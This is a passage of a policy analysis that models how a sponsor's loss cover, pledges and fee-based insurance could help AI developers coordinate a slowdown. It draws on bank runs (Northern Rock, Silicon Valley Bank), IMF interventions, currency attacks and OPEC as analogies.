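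A sponsor will care most about what it must pay if the slowdown succeeds. With a fifth of developers outside, each slowing developer still loses 2 to them when all the others slow, and the sponsor covers 40% of that loss, or 0.8. This is $400 million per developer on the earlier scale, where 10 stands for $5 billion, and the bill grows if the slowdown lasts longer and the outsiders keep gaining customers. Raising the cover to 50% restores the threshold of 3 but increases the payment to 1 per developer.

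A pledge doesn't have this bill, but outsiders still make it less attractive to sign. Each signer loses 2 to them even if every other developer that can sign does so, so no trigger can make the pledge attractive when θ is below 2. A high trigger is also harder to meet when fewer developers can sign. With a signing cost of 0.2, the best trigger falls from 80% to about 62%, and the threshold at the best trigger rises from 2 to 3.8. A pledge with a 90% trigger would never take effect, however worried the signers were.

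A pledge and a backstop work better together than either does alone. With a fifth of developers outside, a trigger of 40% and loss cover of 40% together lower the threshold from 6 to 2.4.

The oil market shows how outsiders can make it hard for a group to keep limiting production. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia held back the most oil to keep prices up, while producers outside OPEC, including Britain, Norway and Mexico, pumped more. Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 2.5 million by the summer of 1985. Saudi Arabia then abandoned its cuts, and prices collapsed. Outsiders weren't the only cause, because OPEC members were also exceeding their quotas.

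The number of outsiders matters less than how much business they can take. If a fifth of developers are outsiders but each takes only half as much business from a slowing company as an ordinary rival would, the threshold is 5 instead of 6, the same as with no outsiders. Rather than buy more cover, a sponsor could spend its money on enforcement, such as inspections of chip sales that keep outsiders from catching up. More cover only compensates the developers that slow and does not stop outsiders from racing.

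### When the offer is bad news

If a sponsor that has said nothing for years suddenly offers to cover part of the loss, developers will ask what it knows. Zwart (2007), in *The mixed blessing of IMF intervention*, analyses this problem in a model of a run on a country. An IMF loan provides money, which calms lenders, but the IMF's belief that the loan is necessary may alarm them. In the model, an IMF with large resources can lend enough to outweigh the bad news. One with small resources may not be able to, and its presence can then make things worse.

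Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, seems to be an example of this. It relied heavily on short-term loans from other financial firms, and in August 2007 that market froze. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Depositors queued outside branches over the following days, in what Kiss describes as Britain's first bank run since 1866. Kiss cites Hyun Song Shin's account that the support itself set off the run, because depositors took it as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

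British deposit insurance at the time covered all of the first £2,000 and 90% of the next £33,000. Somebody with £30,000 in the bank would have lost £2,800 if it failed. If avoiding the queue was worth £30 to that person, a 1.1% chance of failure was enough to justify withdrawing. The insurance could also take months to pay.

On 17 September, the government guaranteed all existing deposits at Northern Rock, and the queues soon disappeared. Two weeks later, regulators ended the 90% rule and covered the first £35,000 in full. As in Madiès' experiments, full cover worked where 90% cover had failed. But the partial insurance and the news of the emergency support undermined depositors' confidence at the same time, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the run each caused.

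Evidence from other banks has a similar problem. Kiss reports a study by Wang of the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the American bank rescue of 2008. It found that a general promise of support calms depositors, but naming a bank as a recipient can start a run on it. Another study, of two large Swiss banks, found that depositors withdrew much more from the one that received state aid. But that bank may have been in worse trouble, in which case depositors would have left even without the aid.

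*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) found that an intervention can also fail because people have learned to ignore it. In its model, speculators attack a currency, and the central bank stops defending it if the share of speculators who attack exceeds the bank's strength. Suppose an attack costs a speculator 0.4 and a successful one pays 1. If the bank can't intervene, speculators with precise private readings of its strength bring the currency down whenever that strength is below 0.6.

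Now suppose the central bank knows its own strength before deciding whether to raise the cost of attacking, for instance by raising interest rates, which also hurts the bank. A very weak bank doesn't think defending the currency is worth that harm, and a strong one doesn't need to act, so intervening reveals that the bank is somewhere in between.

Speculators can react to this in more than one self-fulfilling way. They may decide that a bank that intervenes must be weaker than they thought, which cancels the effect of the higher cost. Intervening is then pointless, so no bank does it, and the currency still falls whenever strength is below 0.6. But if they all treat an intervention that costs the bank 0.3 as a reason to stop attacking, the currency survives at any strength above 0.3. The central bank can't choose which happens. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap and show that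 it persists even if each speculator sees the intervention with some private noise.

The trap disappears if the central bank has to set its policy before it learns its own strength, because the policy then reveals nothing about that strength. A sponsor could avoid the trap in the same way by publishing its terms well before anyone has alarming evidence about acceleration and having them apply automatically. Deposit insurance works this way, since the rules are the same for healthy and failing banks. Offering cover to every developer would also help, because accepting it wouldn't single anyone out.

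For AI developers, though, bad news about acceleration may help, because a higher θ gives them a reason to slow, whereas bad news about a bank gives depositors a reason to withdraw. If the offer of 40% cover leads every developer to raise its estimate of θ by 1, the lowest reading at which developers slow falls from 3 to 2. A well-informed sponsor, such as a government that has seen several companies' internal data, might achieve this with a fairly small offer.

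The same news could also make falling behind look worse. With 40% cover, each increase of 1 in the lone-slowing cost, c, raises the threshold by 0.3. The news therefore still helps unless c rises by more than 3.3 for every 1 that θ rises, or by more than 2 without cover. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that a very powerful uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The letter helped start an American effort to build the bomb first. A government warning that AI is about to improve itself very quickly could likewise lead a developer that cares more about winning than about safety to race to get there first.

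The offer could also lead a developer to expect fewer others to slow. If a developer at the threshold concludes that the sponsor expects few others to slow, and lowers its own estimate of the share slowing from 50% to 40%, the threshold with 40% cover rises from 3 to 3.6. A sponsor can reduce this risk by explaining why it is making the offer and, if possible, announcing at the same time which developers have agreed to slow.

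### When the promise is doubtful or late

A backstop is worth only as much as developers expect to receive. If they see a 50% chance that the sponsor will pay, 40% cover is worth 20% to them, and the threshold is 4 instead of 3. A sponsor can't solve this by doubling its promise to 80% if the larger sum makes developers doubt it more. It would do better to put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays out on agreed terms.

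An underfunded sponsor has a related problem. With five developers, 40% cover could cost up to 6. If the sponsor has only 3 and divides it equally among developers with claims, the threshold is 3.75. Each developer also has to guess how many others will claim. *Experimental evidence on bank runs under partial deposit insurance* reports frequent runs in a laboratory test where the fund was too small to cover every deposit. Runs were more likely when depositors had only vague information about the fund's size. A higher maximum payout also made runs more likely, so a sponsor can't make up for a small fund by advertising generous cover.

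Even people with full insurance may not trust it to pay quickly. Kiss describes a run on an Indian cooperative bank in 2001, after another bank in the same town had failed. Depositors above the insured limit were more likely to withdraw, but among fully insured depositors, those with larger deposits were also more likely to withdraw. One explanation is the time and trouble of getting money from the insurer. An AI developer would face a similar problem if it had to argue for two years about what it had lost.

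In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California failed faster than its backstops could respond. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor, and about 94% of the bank's deposits by value were uninsured. Many of its depositors were technology start-ups that shared the same investors and talked to one another constantly. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank that day.

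The bank could have borrowed more from the Federal Reserve if it had prepared enough collateral and been able to move it in time. Two days after closing the bank, the government promised to protect all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at about $16 billion, which it recovered by charging other banks. A guarantee before the run might have kept the bank open for longer. But the bank had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion, so a guarantee might only have hidden its weakness.

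The $250,000 limit also left the depositors who mattered most with little protection. Capped payments to AI developers would do the same, because they might cover most of a small company's loss but almost none of the leader's. If 40% cover reaches only half of the developers, the threshold falls only to 3.75 instead of 3. If the uncovered developers are the larger ones and account for three-quarters of the share slowing, the threshold is 4.3. Even the covered developers then hesitate, because they know the biggest companies have no protection.

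Developers don't need as fast a response as Silicon Valley Bank did, since they lose customers and staff over months instead of hours. However, a payment schedule can become outdated in that time. Suppose a sponsor fixes its payments when the cost of slowing alone is 10, and faster progress by rivals then raises that cost to 15. The old payments still average 2 for a developer at the threshold, so the threshold becomes 5.5. Payments equal to 40% of the new loss would lower it to 4.5. The sponsor could update the schedule every few months, but each update would give developers another chance to guess what the sponsor knew.

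Paying in advance would avoid the delay, but the developer could use the money to buy chips and resume racing. Krahnke suspects that large early IMF loans similarly help private lenders pull their money out. A sponsor could instead put the whole sum in escrow at the start and release part of it each month after evaluators confirm that the developer is still slowing.

### What a larger promise can fix

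Full cover would solve the problem of fixed expectations, but if every developer accepted it, the sponsor would face larger claims and more moral hazard. *Preventing (panic) bank runs*, by Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia, suggests an alternative. In its experiment, bank depositors could move their money to a priority account, which earned less but paid out even in a run. Anyone who didn't need cash immediately would do better using this account than withdrawing. In theory, depositors who understood this would expect no run and leave their money where it was. The option did reduce the number of runs in the experiment.

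A sponsor could similarly sell developers full loss cover for a fee. Suppose everybody knows that θ is 4, and the fee is 1. A developer that slows and buys the cover gains 3 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to continue. Each developer knows that the others are in the same position, so it can expect all of them to slow. It can then do without the cover and gain 4, and the sponsor pays nothing. However, the sponsor needs a reserve of 13 in case only two of five developers slow, compared with 6 for ordinary cover of 40%. On the $5 billion scale, these reserves are $6.5 billion and $3 billion.

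Outsiders make the fee harder to set. If a fifth of developers never slow, each of the others loses 2 even when they all cooperate. At a fee of 1, they would therefore all buy cover, and each would cost the sponsor a net 1. At a fee of 2.5, a developer still gains 1.5 with cover whatever happens, but gains 2 without it if all the others that can slow do so. Developers that slow then bear their own losses to outsiders, and the sponsor again expects to pay nothing. This works only if θ is safely above the fee, so the more business outsiders take, the higher the danger has to be before a sponsor can make such an offer.

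Like ordinary loss cover, the fee scheme does not reduce a developer's temptation to race while everyone else slows down. To counter that temptation, the sponsor would have to pay developers to stay in, or somebody would have to make leaving more expensive.
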